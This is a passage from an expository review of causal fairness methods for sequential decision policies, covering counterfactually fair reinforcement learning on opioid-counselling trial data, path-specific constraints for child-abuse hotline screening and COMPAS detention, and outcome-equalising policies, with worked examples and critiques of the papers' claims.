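Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss their concern about differences in how people report pain in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*. They cite research that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions than other groups for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. Suppose a policy gives a live call from a counsellor to everyone who reports pain of 6 or more out of 10. Two patients are in the same pain, but one reports 7 and the other, whose group tends to under-report, reports 5, so only the first gets a call. If live calls reduce pain, the second patient will also be worse off the following week, and may again report too little pain to qualify.

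Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, as in the earlier example of the insurer and the red cars. Software that knows a patient's ethnicity could learn that a 5 from one group means the same as a 7 from another. But it can learn this only with an accurate measure of results, and PowerED's risk score also came from patients' own reports. Piette and colleagues think some patients under-reported their risk. If a group under-reports both pain and misuse, its members appear to need little help and to do well without it, so the records contain no sign of the mistake.

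Wang and colleagues trained a new policy on the PowerED trial's records, with the sensitive attribute as an input. The policy tended to favour non-Hispanic patients, and in separate analyses it favoured patients who were younger, male or more educated. Nobody has established that PowerED itself disadvantaged Hispanic patients.

### Changing the attribute but not the past

Wang and colleagues extend counterfactual fairness from a single decision to week t by using the patient's whole history hₜ, which consists of the attribute, all states so far, and all past actions and rewards. They infer the background factors from this history, change the attribute from z to z′, and recompute the states and rewards week by week. They keep the past actions as they were. The policy is fair if, for every action a, every group z′ and every week,

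P( Aₜ(z′) = a | hₜ ) = P( Aₜ(z) = a | hₜ )

where Aₜ(z′) is the action the policy would choose in week t for the recomputed patient.

Two invented equations make it easier to see why the treatment of past actions matters:

- pain report in week 1 = 7 − 2 × group + U₁
- pain report in week 2 = report in week 1 − 2 × live call in week 1 + U₂

The clinic's old rule gives a live call to anyone who reports 6 or more. A patient in group 1, with both background factors at zero, reports 5, gets a recorded call and reports 5 again in week 2. The same patient would have reported 7 in week 1 if they had been in group 0, and 7 again in week 2 even with the same recorded call. A new policy that keeps the cut-off at 6 would give this patient a live call in group 0 and a recorded one in group 1, so it is unfair.

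If we also let the past call change, the patient in group 0 would have had a live call in week 1 and reported 5 in week 2. The cut-off would then seem fair to this patient in week 2, because the old rule favoured group 0 and would already have reduced the pain. Wang and colleagues hold past actions fixed so that the fairness of a new policy does not depend on the policy before it.

The drawback is that the definition does not require the clinic to make up for the live call that the patient missed in week 1. From week 2 onwards, a fair policy treats the patient like someone in group 0 who also missed that call, even though the same patient would have received it in group 0.

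Wang and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which a patient's chance of each action must be the same whatever the past actions had been. This would correct for earlier unfair decisions, but it would also stop the policy from using the effects of past calls. If live calls had greatly reduced one patient's pain, that patient's chance of each action would have to be the same as if those calls had never happened. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the best policy under this definition to have a lower value.

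Both definitions restrict only decisions. A policy can satisfy either definition while one group ends the twelve weeks with more pain and more opioid misuse, for example because its members respond less to the calls or get worse care elsewhere.

### A state that doesn't depend on the patient's group

To find fair policies, Wang and colleagues estimate the state that each patient would have in every group and give the algorithm a list of these states, always in the same order, as the patient's new state. The patient in the example has a week-1 report of 7 in group 0 and 5 in group 1, so the new state is (7, 5). If the patient had belonged to group 0, the 7 would have been the observed report and the 5 the estimate, but the list would still have been (7, 5). With PowERED's two pain measures and two groups, the new state has four numbers.

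Any policy that uses only this stacked state is counterfactually fair, because changing the patient's group doesn't change the policy's input. The policy may give live calls when the first number is at least 6, when the average is at least 6, or by a more complicated formula. A policy that also uses earlier stacked states, counterfactual rewards and past actions is still fair, since these don't change with the group either.

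Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, these are the only fair policies. A fair policy must treat every version of a patient alike, so it can use only information that doesn't distinguish the actual version from the others, and the stacked history contains all of that information.

This leaves many more policies than the college had when it had to hold a lottery to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The difference arises because Wang and colleagues assume that a patient's history determines the background factors exactly. Each patient therefore has only one possible state in each other group, whereas a college applicant could have had many different scores with another race. If pain reports left as much uncertainty about a patient's counterfactual state, exact fairness could again require a lottery.

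The method adjusts the rewards in a similar way. For each week, it estimates the reward the patient would have had in each group, then averages these rewards, weighted by each group's share of the population. If 90% of people are in group 0, and a patient would have a reward of 5 there and 4 in group 1, the averaged reward is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. The purpose of this step is to find the fair policy with the highest value, and fairness itself doesn't require it. The stacked state doesn't reveal which group a patient is in, so the average is the reward the clinic should expect from a patient with that state.

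The average also gives more weight to the larger group when groups respond differently. Suppose a live call, compared with a recorded one, would lower a patient's risk score by 1 point if the patient were in group 1, but raise it by 0.1 points if the same patient were in group 0. If 5% of people are in group 1, the expected benefit of the live call is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045 points, so the best fair policy gives both versions of the patient a recorded call. Such patients in group 1 miss a live call that would have helped them, because the clinic is not allowed to offer it to them alone.

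### Why one rule is enough for every week

Wang and colleagues prove that the best fair policy can be stationary, meaning that it applies the same rule every week and uses only the current stacked state. Such a policy can do at least as well as any other policy that uses the stacked history, including one that changes its rule from week to week.

The argument is that the stacked states and averaged rewards form an ordinary Markov decision process. Each version of the patient moves to a new state that depends only on its current state, the call it receives and new background factors. Once the current states of all versions are known, earlier weeks therefore add no information about what happens next. In any such process with a discounted return, some stationary policy has the highest value.

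This makes learning much easier, since the records from all twelve weeks can help estimate a single rule. But it requires the equations to stay the same from week to week. PowERED's designers made the week of the programme an input to their software, which allowed calls to have different effects at different stages.

Once the data are in this form, a standard algorithm can learn the policy. Both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use fitted Q iteration. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. The steps are:

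1. Start with an arbitrary estimate of Q.
2. For each recorded week, calculate a target: the averaged reward plus γ times the highest current value of Q in the next state.
3. Fit a model, such as a neural network, that predicts these targets from the states and actions.
4. Use the fitted model as the new estimate of Q, and repeat.

If a patient's averaged reward is 5, γ is 0.9, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 54, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 54 = 53.6. After about a hundred rounds, the policy chooses the action with the highest Q in each state.

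A clinic that used such a policy would still have to record each patient's ethnicity, because the software can't work out the missing states without it. The software would also have to store last week's estimates, since it needs them to calculate this week's.

### Estimating the states that nobody observed

Wang and colleagues assume additive noise. In their model, this week's state is an average that depends on the group, the previous state and the previous action, plus a background factor. The part of a patient's report that the average doesn't explain is then the same in every group, which gives

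state in the other group = observed state − average in own group + average in the other group

Each average is taken over people with the same previous state and action. For the other group, the method uses the patient's counterfactual state from the previous week rather than the observed one, so it has to work forwards from the first week.

Additive noise means that a background factor shifts the state by the same amount in both groups. Zhang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the state always rises with the background factor, and then match percentiles. A patient whose background factor is higher than 75% of people's will report more pain than 75% of comparable people in either group.

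Suppose that first-week pain reports are spread evenly between 2 and 6 in group 1, and between 3 and 9 in group 0. A patient in group 1 who reports 5 is at the 75th percentile, three quarters of the way from 2 to 6. The 75th percentile in group 0 is 3 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.5, so quantile matching gives the patient a counterfactual report of 7.5. The additive method subtracts the group 1 average, 4, and adds the group 0 average, 6, which gives 5 − 4 + 6 = 7. If reports in group 0 were spread evenly between 4 and 8, the two distributions would differ only in their averages, and both methods would give 7.

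In the second week, the method finds the patient's percentile among people in group 1 who reported 5 and had the same call. It then looks up the value at that percentile among people in group 0 who reported 7.5 and had the same call. There may be few or no such people, so in practice a statistical model estimates the percentiles. Zhang and colleagues use the 1st through the 99th.

They suggest their assumption is plausible when the background factor is the pain a patient actually feels and the state is the pain the patient reports. More pain should lead to higher reports in every group, even if some groups report less of it. The assumption fails if a factor raises one group's reports and lowers another's, or if several background factors affect a report in ways that a single number can't summarise.

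### Results for 207 patients

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on twelve weeks of records from 207 PowerED patients. They used 80% of the data to learn policies and the rest to test them, and repeated the analysis 50 times. Their unfairness score is the share of weekly decisions in which a policy would choose a different call if the patient belonged to the other group.

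| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all inputs, including the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Attribute removed | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Stacked state, additive noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Stacked state, quantile matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing the attribute eliminated most of the measured unfairness in every case. For ethnicity, it lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.17, and quantile matching lowered it to 0.10. For sex, removing the attribute worked better than quantile matching. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because sex has little connection with the pain reports. If so, there would be almost nothing left to correct, and errors in the estimated states would add more unfairness than quantile matching removed.

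The result for ethnicity, which looks like the strongest argument for quantile matching, depends on very few people. Only 10 of the 228 patients in the trial were Hispanic. To estimate what everyone else would have reported in the first week if they had been Hispanic, the method has to estimate 99 percentiles from at most ten first-week reports. A test set with a fifth of the patients would contain about two Hispanic people.

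The score also depends on unobserved states, which Zhang and colleagues estimated with their own quantile procedure, trained on the whole dataset. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the score depends on the quality of these estimates. Wang and colleagues had earlier tested the additive method on the same trial, but they calculated the score with a different model, in which each report is an average plus normally distributed noise. Their scores for ethnicity were 0.39 with all inputs, 0.21 with ethnicity removed and 0.16 with the additive method. In the 2026 comparison, the additive method did no better than removal. Each method did best for ethnicity when the scoring model resembled its own assumptions. The analyses also differed in other ways, so this may not fully explain the different rankings, but it is a good reason to treat both with caution.

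Even a perfectly accurate score would count a switch between the two recorded calls the same as the loss of a live call, and it wouldn't show which group gets the better treatment. A score of 0.10 could mean that Hispanic patients lose a live call with a counsellor in one week out of ten because of their ethnicity, or that their ethnicity only changes the length of a recording.

### How much fairness costs

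The policies had almost identical values, from 56.92 to 57.49 across all four attributes and every method, including random choice. For ethnicity, random choice had a value of 56.92 and quantile matching 57.26, while the standard deviations across repeated runs were about 0.7. The policy without ethnicity as an input had the highest value for that attribute, 57.36, slightly more than the policy with all inputs. Extra information can't lower the best achievable value, so this difference is probably noise.

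The reason is that patients had little room to improve. The weekly reward is 7 minus the risk score, so it can't exceed 6. With γ at 0.9, a patient who had the best score every week forever would have a return of 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. Piette and colleagues report that patients had the best possible score in 80.9% of the weeks for which they answered at least one monitoring call. Choosing calls at random therefore achieves about 95% of the maximum return. In the ethnicity analysis, the best policy's return is 0.44 higher than that of random choice, which is 0.044 points a week on the seven-point risk scale. Because the data show so little benefit from choosing calls well, they can hardly be used to measure how much of that benefit is lost when the policy has to be fair.

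The analysis also leaves out the main constraint on the original programme, which was counsellors' time. The reward includes no penalty for using it, and the policies have no limit on live calls. If live calls worked best for everyone, a policy could give one to every patient every week, which would be fair and have the highest value. PowerED existed because health services can't afford that. With a fixed number of counsellors, a live call for one patient means a recorded call for another. Zhang and colleagues leave such limits to future research.

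It is also unclear how much a patient loses by not getting a live call. Wang and colleagues describe live counselling as the more effective option, but PowerED's software assigned it less often as the evidence accumulated. Patients completed only 58.6% of their assigned live calls. Groups with equal chances of being offered a call could still receive unequal amounts of counselling if one group finds it harder to be free for twenty minutes.

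### Tests with known counterfactuals

In a simulation, researchers write the equations, so they can check what would have happened to each simulated patient if that patient had belonged to another group. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the PowerED data, then used it to generate records of 1,000 patients for learning and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the unfairness scores and the share of the benefit of learning that each policy kept. That benefit is the difference in value between the policy with all inputs and random choice.

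| Attribute | Unfairness, attribute removed | Unfairness, quantile matching | Benefit kept, attribute removed | Benefit kept, quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.168 | 0.109 | 100% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 0.083 | 0.091 | 80% | 70% |
| Sex | 0.118 | 0.099 | 95% | 93% |
| Age | 0.155 | 0.113 | 89% | 78% |

Here the advantage of quantile matching for ethnicity disappears. A simpler method that matches percentiles separately each week, without following the patient's earlier states, did better than both policies in the table, with a score of 0.053. For the other three attributes, quantile matching was fairer than removal but had a somewhat lower value, giving up between 7% and 30% of the benefit of learning. That benefit was less than a tenth of a point a week on the risk scale, so the average patient lost very little. The same percentages could be important in a programme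 where the right choice made more difference.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with invented equations in which the attribute had a strong effect and the noise was not additive. Quantile matching produced fairer policies than every alternative except random choice. Its unfairness score fell as the number of people in the training data rose, and was about 0.04 with 1,000 people and 20 time steps. The additive method was less fair, and its results varied widely between runs. When the noise was additive, the two methods performed about equally well.

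With 500 people, estimating 9 percentiles instead of 99 raised the unfairness score from 0.044 to 0.085, but it also slightly raised the policy's value. The cruder estimates left more information about the attribute in the data, which the policy could use to increase the reward. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a compromise more deliberately, by combining the fair policy with the unconstrained one and giving more weight to whichever aim matters more.

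Errors could build up over time, since each week's estimate depends on the one before. Zhang and colleagues tested this with training records of 10 to 100 time steps, and unfairness fell slightly as the records grew longer, possibly because they contained more data for estimating the percentiles. The method also worked fairly well when its assumptions were broken. For example, as the researchers moved further from the assumption of a single background factor, the unfairness score in one simulated environment levelled off at about 0.1.

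A second real dataset has many more people but a weaker link between the attribute and the states. The Intern Health Study followed 1,565 medical interns in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, an app either sent an intern a notification meant to improve wellbeing or sent nothing. The state was the intern's steps, sleep and mood, and the reward was the next week's mood. Zhang and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute, and this time they trained the scoring model on a separate part of the data.

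The policy with all inputs had an unfairness score of 0.14. Removing sex reduced it to 0.07, quantile matching to 0.06 and the additive method to 0.05. The methods differed more in data generated to resemble the study, where the true counterfactuals were known. There, the score was 0.096 after removing sex, 0.039 with quantile matching and 0.015 with the additive method, which makes a simpler assumption. The additive policy also kept about 95% of the benefit of learning.

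## Screening child-abuse reports and detaining defendants as if unfair influences were absent

The policies for the opioid programme restrict only how a patient's group affects decisions. In 2019, Nabi and colleagues tried to restrict the effects of a sensitive attribute on both decisions and outcomes. Their main example is a child abuse and neglect hotline, whose staff decide after each call whether to send a caseworker to the family.

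Hotlines in the United States receive more than four million child-abuse reports a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and can't investigate all of them. A needless investigation burdens a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which gets about 15,000 calls a year, uses a model that predicts how likely an investigation is to end with the child's removal from home.

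Nabi and colleagues distinguish retrospective from prospective bias. Retrospective bias is already in the records. If staff used to investigate Black families on weaker evidence, the records will contain more removals of Black children, and software trained on them may rate similar families as riskier. Prospective bias comes from the new policy, for example when it gives weight to race. Deleting race from the policy's inputs does not remove the retrospective bias, and a new policy could still use race even if the records were perfectly accurate.

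### Who decides which influences are fair

In the hotline's causal graph, race can affect the decision directly or through mediators, such as earlier reports about the family. The decision then affects whether the child is separated from the family or hospitalized. Nabi and colleagues consider a direct effect of race on the decision clearly impermissible, but they might allow an effect through mediators that help to predict abuse. For separations, they would forbid both the direct path from race to separation and the path through the hotline's decision.

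Nabi and Shpitser introduced this approach for predictions in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017). They argue that which influences count as unfair depends on the field. If women do worse on a strength test, for example, it can be fair for a construction firm to use the test but unfair for an accounting firm to do so. For the direct path, they cite a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

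Nabi and colleagues want policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public to decide which causal paths are fair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes this as an advantage, because a causal graph makes people state their value judgements openly. But they also have to agree on what causes what. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports a survey about predicting crime in which respondents disagreed more about whether a feature causes the outcome than about its non-causal properties. A hotline's panel could likewise disagree about whether receiving public assistance is causally linked to neglect.

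Software can't yet settle such disputes. *Causal Humility* (2026) describes three algorithms that inferred causal graphs from the same income records. One found several paths from sex to salary, but no path from a protected attribute appeared in all three graphs.

Some ways of sorting the paths are also impossible to put into practice. Suppose a panel lets race affect the decision through earlier reports, but not through earlier reports that lead to a police record. To separate these paths, the hotline would need to know what happens when the same family has both the earlier reports it would have had as one race and those it would have had as the other, and no records contain this. Nabi and Shpitser suggest forbidding a larger set of paths whose joint effect can be estimated, which works if the effects are all in the same direction. Otherwise, they would rather wait for a better method than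 make an improper correction.

### The two effects to be removed

Let S be the family's group, X the baseline covariates that the group doesn't affect, M the permitted mediators, A the decision and Y the outcome. Nabi and colleagues want both of these path-specific effects to be zero:

effect on decisions = E[ A(s, M(s′)) ] − E[ A(s′) ]  
effect on outcomes = E[ Y(s, M(s′)) ] − E[ Y(s′) ]

As in the formula for a direct effect on admissions, the group changes from s′ to s while the mediators keep the values they would have in group s′, written M(s′). Each formula therefore measures every influence of the group except the one through M. The effect on outcomes includes the path through the hotline's decision.

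If the graph is right and the data include all common causes, the effect on outcomes can be calculated from the records as

Σ { E[ Y | s, m, x ] − E[ Y | s′, m, x ] } · p(m | s′, x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over all values of the mediators and covariates. In an invented example with no covariates, the only mediator is whether there was an earlier report about the family, and the outcome is separation.

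| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Families with an earlier report | 30% | 50% |
| Separated, among those with an earlier report | 20% | 30% |
| Separated, among those without one | 5% | 10% |
| Separated overall | 9.5% | 20% |

The impermissible effect is the gap between the groups among families with the same history, weighted by how common each history is in group 0: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 percentage points. The other 4 points of the overall gap come from group 1's larger number of earlier reports, an influence this panel has decided to allow.

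Nabi and colleagues combine separations and hospital stays into a single score, Y. The effect on Y could be zero even if one group had a higher rate of separations, as long as fewer hospital stays offset it. A panel that cares about separations would have to constrain them on their own.

### Learning a policy in a "fair world"

Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world" is the probability distribution closest to the real one among those in which the impermissible effects are zero or within a small tolerance of it. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. In practice, they fit a statistical model by maximum likelihood while constraining the estimated impermissible effects to be close to zero.

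A hotline can't change how courts, caseworkers and families behave, so Nabi and colleagues leave the model of outcomes alone. They alter only the models of the group and the mediators, p(S | X) and p(M | S, X). For a single decision, learning by Q-learning then works as follows:

1. Fit the models of the group and the mediators under the constraint, which gives the fair-world probabilities p\*(s, m | x).
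2. Use the original records to estimate Q(x, s, m, a), the expected outcome of decision a for a family with these characteristics.
3. Average over groups and mediators: Q\*(x, a) = Σ p\*(s, m | x) · Q(x, s, m, a).
4. Choose the decision with the highest Q\*.

When there are several decisions in a row, the algorithm starts with the last and works backwards. The software can resample instead of averaging, replacing each family's group and mediators with random draws from the fair world and deciding as if these were real.

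Value search looks for the best policy within a limited set, such as rules based on a weighted sum of characteristics. It estimates each rule's expected outcome from the cases in which the old decision agreed with the rule. Cases in which that decision was unlikely get more weight because they also represent similar cases that received a different decision. The fair version replaces each record with several copies that have redrawn groups and mediators.

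Whichever version a hotline uses, it has to ignore the caller's information about the family's actual group and mediators, such as earlier reports, because these come from the real, unfair world. Suppose a visit is worth 6 points if there was an earlier report and −5 if there wasn't, and 40% of families in the fair world have one. A visit is then worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6 points on average, so the hotline visits nobody, including the families with earlier reports. With resampling, it visits 40% of families, chosen by lot regardless of their own history. This is a serious loss, because the policy can't use earlier reports at all, even though the panel decided that race may affect the decision through them.

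### Testing the guarantee

According to Theorem 2 in the paper, both effects are zero in the distribution that combines the constrained models of the group and mediators with the unaltered model of outcomes. Nabi and colleagues write that this holds for any policy. If so, the hotline could pick whichever policy works best without checking its effect on outcomes.

A small counterexample shows this isn't true. Suppose that 70% of children in group 0 are safe a year later, with or without a visit. In group 1, 60% are safe without a visit and 80% with one. Mediators play no role, the groups are equal in size, and the hotline has so far decided by coin toss. In the records, 70% of children in each group are safe, and both groups get visits equally often. Neither effect needs correcting, so the fair world is the same as the real one. The best policy that ignores the group is to visit everyone,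 which raises the average from 70% to 75%. But under that policy, 80% of children in group 1 are safe and 70% in group 0, so the group changes the outcome by ten percentage points.

The proof errs by taking the expected outcome for each combination of group, mediators and covariates from the records. This expected outcome is an average over the old decisions, so a new policy changes it. The step is valid if a visit has the same effect in both groups and the old rule treated families with the same characteristics alike. Otherwise, the hotline would have to calculate the effect under the new policy. The fair world would then depend on the policy, so the algorithm would have to find both together.

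A fair world of the required kind may also not exist. In the example with earlier reports, the impermissible effect is a weighted average of a 10-point gap and a 5-point gap. Redrawing the mediators changes only the weights, so the effect cannot reach zero. This method can remove the effect only if group 1 does worse than group 0 with some histories and better with others. Even then, it would make the gaps cancel by changing how many families have each history, without changing the gap within each history.

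The software can nevertheless report that it has succeeded. The estimator in the paper averages over the real records and divides each group's contribution by the probability that the model gives to that group. If the two groups are equal in size, the correct estimate in this example is

0.5 × 0.16 / 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.095 / 0.5 = 0.065,

where 16% is the separation rate group 1 would have with group 0's histories. If the constrained model puts 63% of families in group 1, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.63 − 0.5 × 0.095 / 0.37, which is almost exactly zero. The constraint is satisfied because the model is wrong about the size of the groups, and the same share of families in each group still lose their children.

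For real families, the method limits decisions more than the panel asked and guarantees nothing about outcomes. With a single decision, the policy depends only on covariates that a family's group doesn't affect, plus random draws if the hotline resamples, so the group can't influence the decision even along permitted paths. With several decisions, this protection is weaker because later decisions can use earlier results, which depend on the family's actual group.

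Outcomes still depend on the actual group and mediators. If courts remove children from group 1 more readily after the same kind of visit, they will continue to do so. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the related criticism that the method does not constrain the distribution of real outcomes given the group and covariates. It describes the method as planning in a "projection" of the real process from which unfair information has been removed.

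### Experiments with synthetic data and COMPAS

Nabi and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 synthetic records with two decisions each. The effect of S on the outcome was 1.918, and they required it to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Method | Expected outcome, unconstrained policy | Expected outcome, fair policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Value search | 7.62 | 6.27 |

The existing decisions had an expected outcome of 4.82, so the fair policies kept about half of the improvement available without the constraint. In a simpler test with one decision, where the existing decisions had an expected outcome of 0.24, the constraint lowered the expected outcome under Q-learning from 1.41 to 1.19. The drop was smaller, from 1.38 to 1.31, under a third method, g-estimation, which models the difference each decision makes compared with a default.

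These figures show how much the constraint reduced performance, but not whether it worked. Nabi and colleagues don't report how strongly S affected the outcome under the new policies, but their equations suggest that it still had an effect. In the two-decision test, the equation for the outcome contains the term S × (1 + X₁ + X₂ + …), where the remaining items are never negative. X₁ averages about 0.8 and X₂ averages zero, so this term alone gives group 1 an average advantage of at least 1.8 points, which no policy that ignores S can remove.

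The second experiment used data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a Northpointe risk score that US courts have used when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Nabi and Shpitser had already used these data to predict reoffending, treating the path through prior convictions as fair and the direct path from race as unfair. In their unconstrained model, being Black instead of white multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%.

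They lost more accuracy when they predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year from census-style records of 48,842 people. Removing both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%.

For the policy experiment, Nabi and colleagues used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants. The data didn't include detention decisions, so they assumed that everyone with a score of 7 or more out of 10 was detained, which was 28.9% of defendants. They also had to invent a utility:

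- −1 for detaining someone
- +1 for releasing someone who doesn't reoffend
- −θ for releasing someone who does

If a defendant has probability r of reoffending, release is worth (1 − r) − θr. This is less than −1 when r is greater than 2 / (1 + θ). With θ at 1, the best policy never detains anyone. With θ at 2, it detains defendants whose risk is above 67%, and with θ at 3, those above 50%.

For most values of θ, the fair policy had a smaller gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants than the unconstrained policy, but didn't eliminate it. When θ was between 2 and 3, both policies detained fewer people overall than the assumed existing rule. When θ was above 3, both detained more, though with a smaller racial gap. A policy with a fairness constraint can therefore detain many more people, depending on how bad the court thinks it is to release someone who reoffends.

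Nabi and colleagues suggest that also blocking the path through prior convictions would shrink the gap further. But a policy that averages over race and convictions can't take a defendant's own record into account. If they calculated the policy as described, the remaining gap must come from age and sex, the only other inputs. The policy would also detain some first-time defendants because of their age and sex, and release some defendants with long records.

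The utility is also a problem for outcome fairness because it measures how good each result is for the decision-maker, not for the defendant. Limiting the effect of race on the utility therefore doesn't ensure that Black and white defendants fare equally well.

### What later work has improved

In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), Nabi and colleagues try to reduce the loss of information, though only for predictions. They point out that the earlier procedure's constrained optimisation is hard to solve and can end in a poor solution, and that averaging over variables wastes data. When the forbidden paths include the direct one, they can rewrite the model so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient, which standard software can set to zero. They also train the model on old and new cases together so that it can use the new people's own characteristics, but this means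 retraining it for each new case if cases arrive one at a time.

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, found an explicit formula for the most accurate prediction that satisfies such a constraint. For predictions judged by their squared error, it is

fair prediction = best prediction − Θ · D(z) / σ²

Θ is the unfair effect in the best predictions. D(z) measures how much the effect changes when the prediction for people with characteristics z changes, and σ² is the average of D². The formula makes the largest corrections where a small change most reduces the effect, which tends to be among people with rare combinations of characteristics.

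Suppose group membership is the only characteristic, and the unfair effect is 0.75 in favour of group 1. If the groups are equal in size, the formula lowers every prediction in group 1 by 0.375 and raises every prediction in group 0 by 0.375. If group 1 makes up 90% of people, its predictions fall by only 0.075, while those in group 0 rise by 0.675. This is the best solution statistically, but Nabi and Benkeser warn that it changes some people's predictions much more than others'. They suggest checking who these people are, and possibly requiring fairness separately for people with different covariates.

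*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) limits how unfair a classifier is to each individual, rather than limiting the average unfair effect. It calculates an upper bound on this individual unfairness from the data and trains the classifier to keep that bound close to zero.

Other researchers have kept the idea of a fair world but replaced the averaging. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) and *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) translate each person's characteristics into the values they would have in a world where the sensitive attribute has no effect. People keep their rank, much as patients keep their percentile in Zhang and colleagues' method for pain reports. A hotline could then treat a family with many earlier reports differently from one with few, which the 2019 method can't do. This requires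 a stronger assumption about ranks, which no data can test.

Gultchin and colleagues give up the fair world and ask what the available actions can do about differences in real outcomes. They split the expected outcome into three parts:

E[ Y | a, s, x ] = f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x)

No policy can change f, and h is the same for both groups. Their constraint limits the difference between the groups in g, the part of the action's effect that depends on the group. They also propose an alternative that requires the gain over the existing policy to have the same distribution in each group.

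This avoids any claim about redrawn people, but the first constraint can have a perverse result. In the coin-toss example, let f be the share of children who are safe without a visit, 70% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Then g is the 20 points that a visit adds in group 1. The difference in g is zero only if the hotline visits no one in group 1, which leaves that group ten points behind. The split into f and g isn't unique, and with a different choice of f the same constraint would permit the coin toss, which gives both groups 70%.

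Bian and colleagues constrain the groups' expected outcomes themselves, and in 2026 they worked out when a policy can make these equal.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection workers in one county could see an algorithm's risk score for some reports but not for others. With the tool, the share of reports about Black children that led to an investigation fell by 13 percentage points. In every estimate, the racial gap among children with similar risk scores shrank, possibly to zero. But the estimates are imprecise because the sample included only 170 Black children, and they cover only investigations, not what happened to the children afterwards.

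## Pricing motor insurance and selecting trainees for equal results

An insurer could give a man and a woman with the same driving record the same risk label and the same premium, but pay one of them more slowly after an accident. Bian and colleagues use an example like this to explain why fair decisions may not be enough. Their method constrains the results people can expect under the new policy, unlike the fair-world method applied to families reported to the child-abuse hotline.

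They also separate the reward that the decision-maker wants to maximise, such as an insurer's revenue, from the result that should be equal across groups, such as the customer's welfare. The two can be the same. The organisers of a training programme for entrepreneurs may want as many graduates as possible to work in start-ups, and also want men and women to have the same chance of doing so.

### Fairness for people who look alike, and for the same person

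Let f(s, x, a) be the expected welfare of a person in group s with covariates x who gets action a, and let π(s, x) be that person's chance of the positive action. Under policy π, the person can expect

f^π(s, x) = (1 − π(s, x)) · f(s, x, 0) + π(s, x) · f(s, x, 1).

Bian and colleagues apply two criteria to actions and to outcomes. In the table, s′ is the other group and x′ denotes the covariates the same person would have had in that group.

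| Criterion | For actions | For outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | π(s, x) = π(s′, x) | f^π(s, x) = f^π(s′, x) |
| Counterfactual fairness | π(s, x) = π(s′, x′) | f^π(s, x) = f^π(s′, x′) |

In one example, a college applicant called Nancy scores 59 on a test and would have scored 50 as a man. Equal opportunity requires the college to give her the same chance of admission as a man who scored 59, while counterfactual fairness requires the same chance as a man who scored 50. When applied to outcomes, both criteria make the same comparisons for the chance of graduating with honours.

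"Equal opportunity" usually refers to a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. It requires that people who merit a positive decision, such as borrowers who would repay, have the same chance of getting one in every group. Bian and colleagues use the name for a different criterion, which compares people with the same observed covariates, whether or not they merit a positive decision. Their criterion therefore does not detect any disadvantage that affects people through those covariates.

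### When a policy can equalise outcomes

A decision-maker can move a group's expected outcome anywhere between f(s, x, 0) and f(s, x, 1) by changing how often it uses the positive action. Equal outcomes are possible if the two groups' ranges overlap for every covariate profile x, which Bian and colleagues prove in two cases. If the same action is better for both groups, each group must do at least as well under that action as the other group does under the alternative. If a different action is better for each group, neither group may do strictly better than the other under both actions.

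In the school from the opening section, pass rates can range from 0.3 to 0.7 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 0.5 in group 1. The ranges overlap between 0.3 and 0.5, so the school can equalise pass rates. If tutoring could raise group 1's pass rate only to 0.25, no policy could equalise them.

Equal outcomes from equal treatment require more. Let d₀ be group 1's outcome minus group 0's without the action, and d₁ the same difference with it. If both groups get the action with chance π, the remaining gap is

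(1 − π) · d₀ + π · d₁,

which can be zero only if d₀ and d₁ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. The school fails this test because group 0 is ahead by 0.1 without tutoring and by 0.2 with it. With more than two actions, equal treatment can equalise outcomes only if no group is ahead under all of them.

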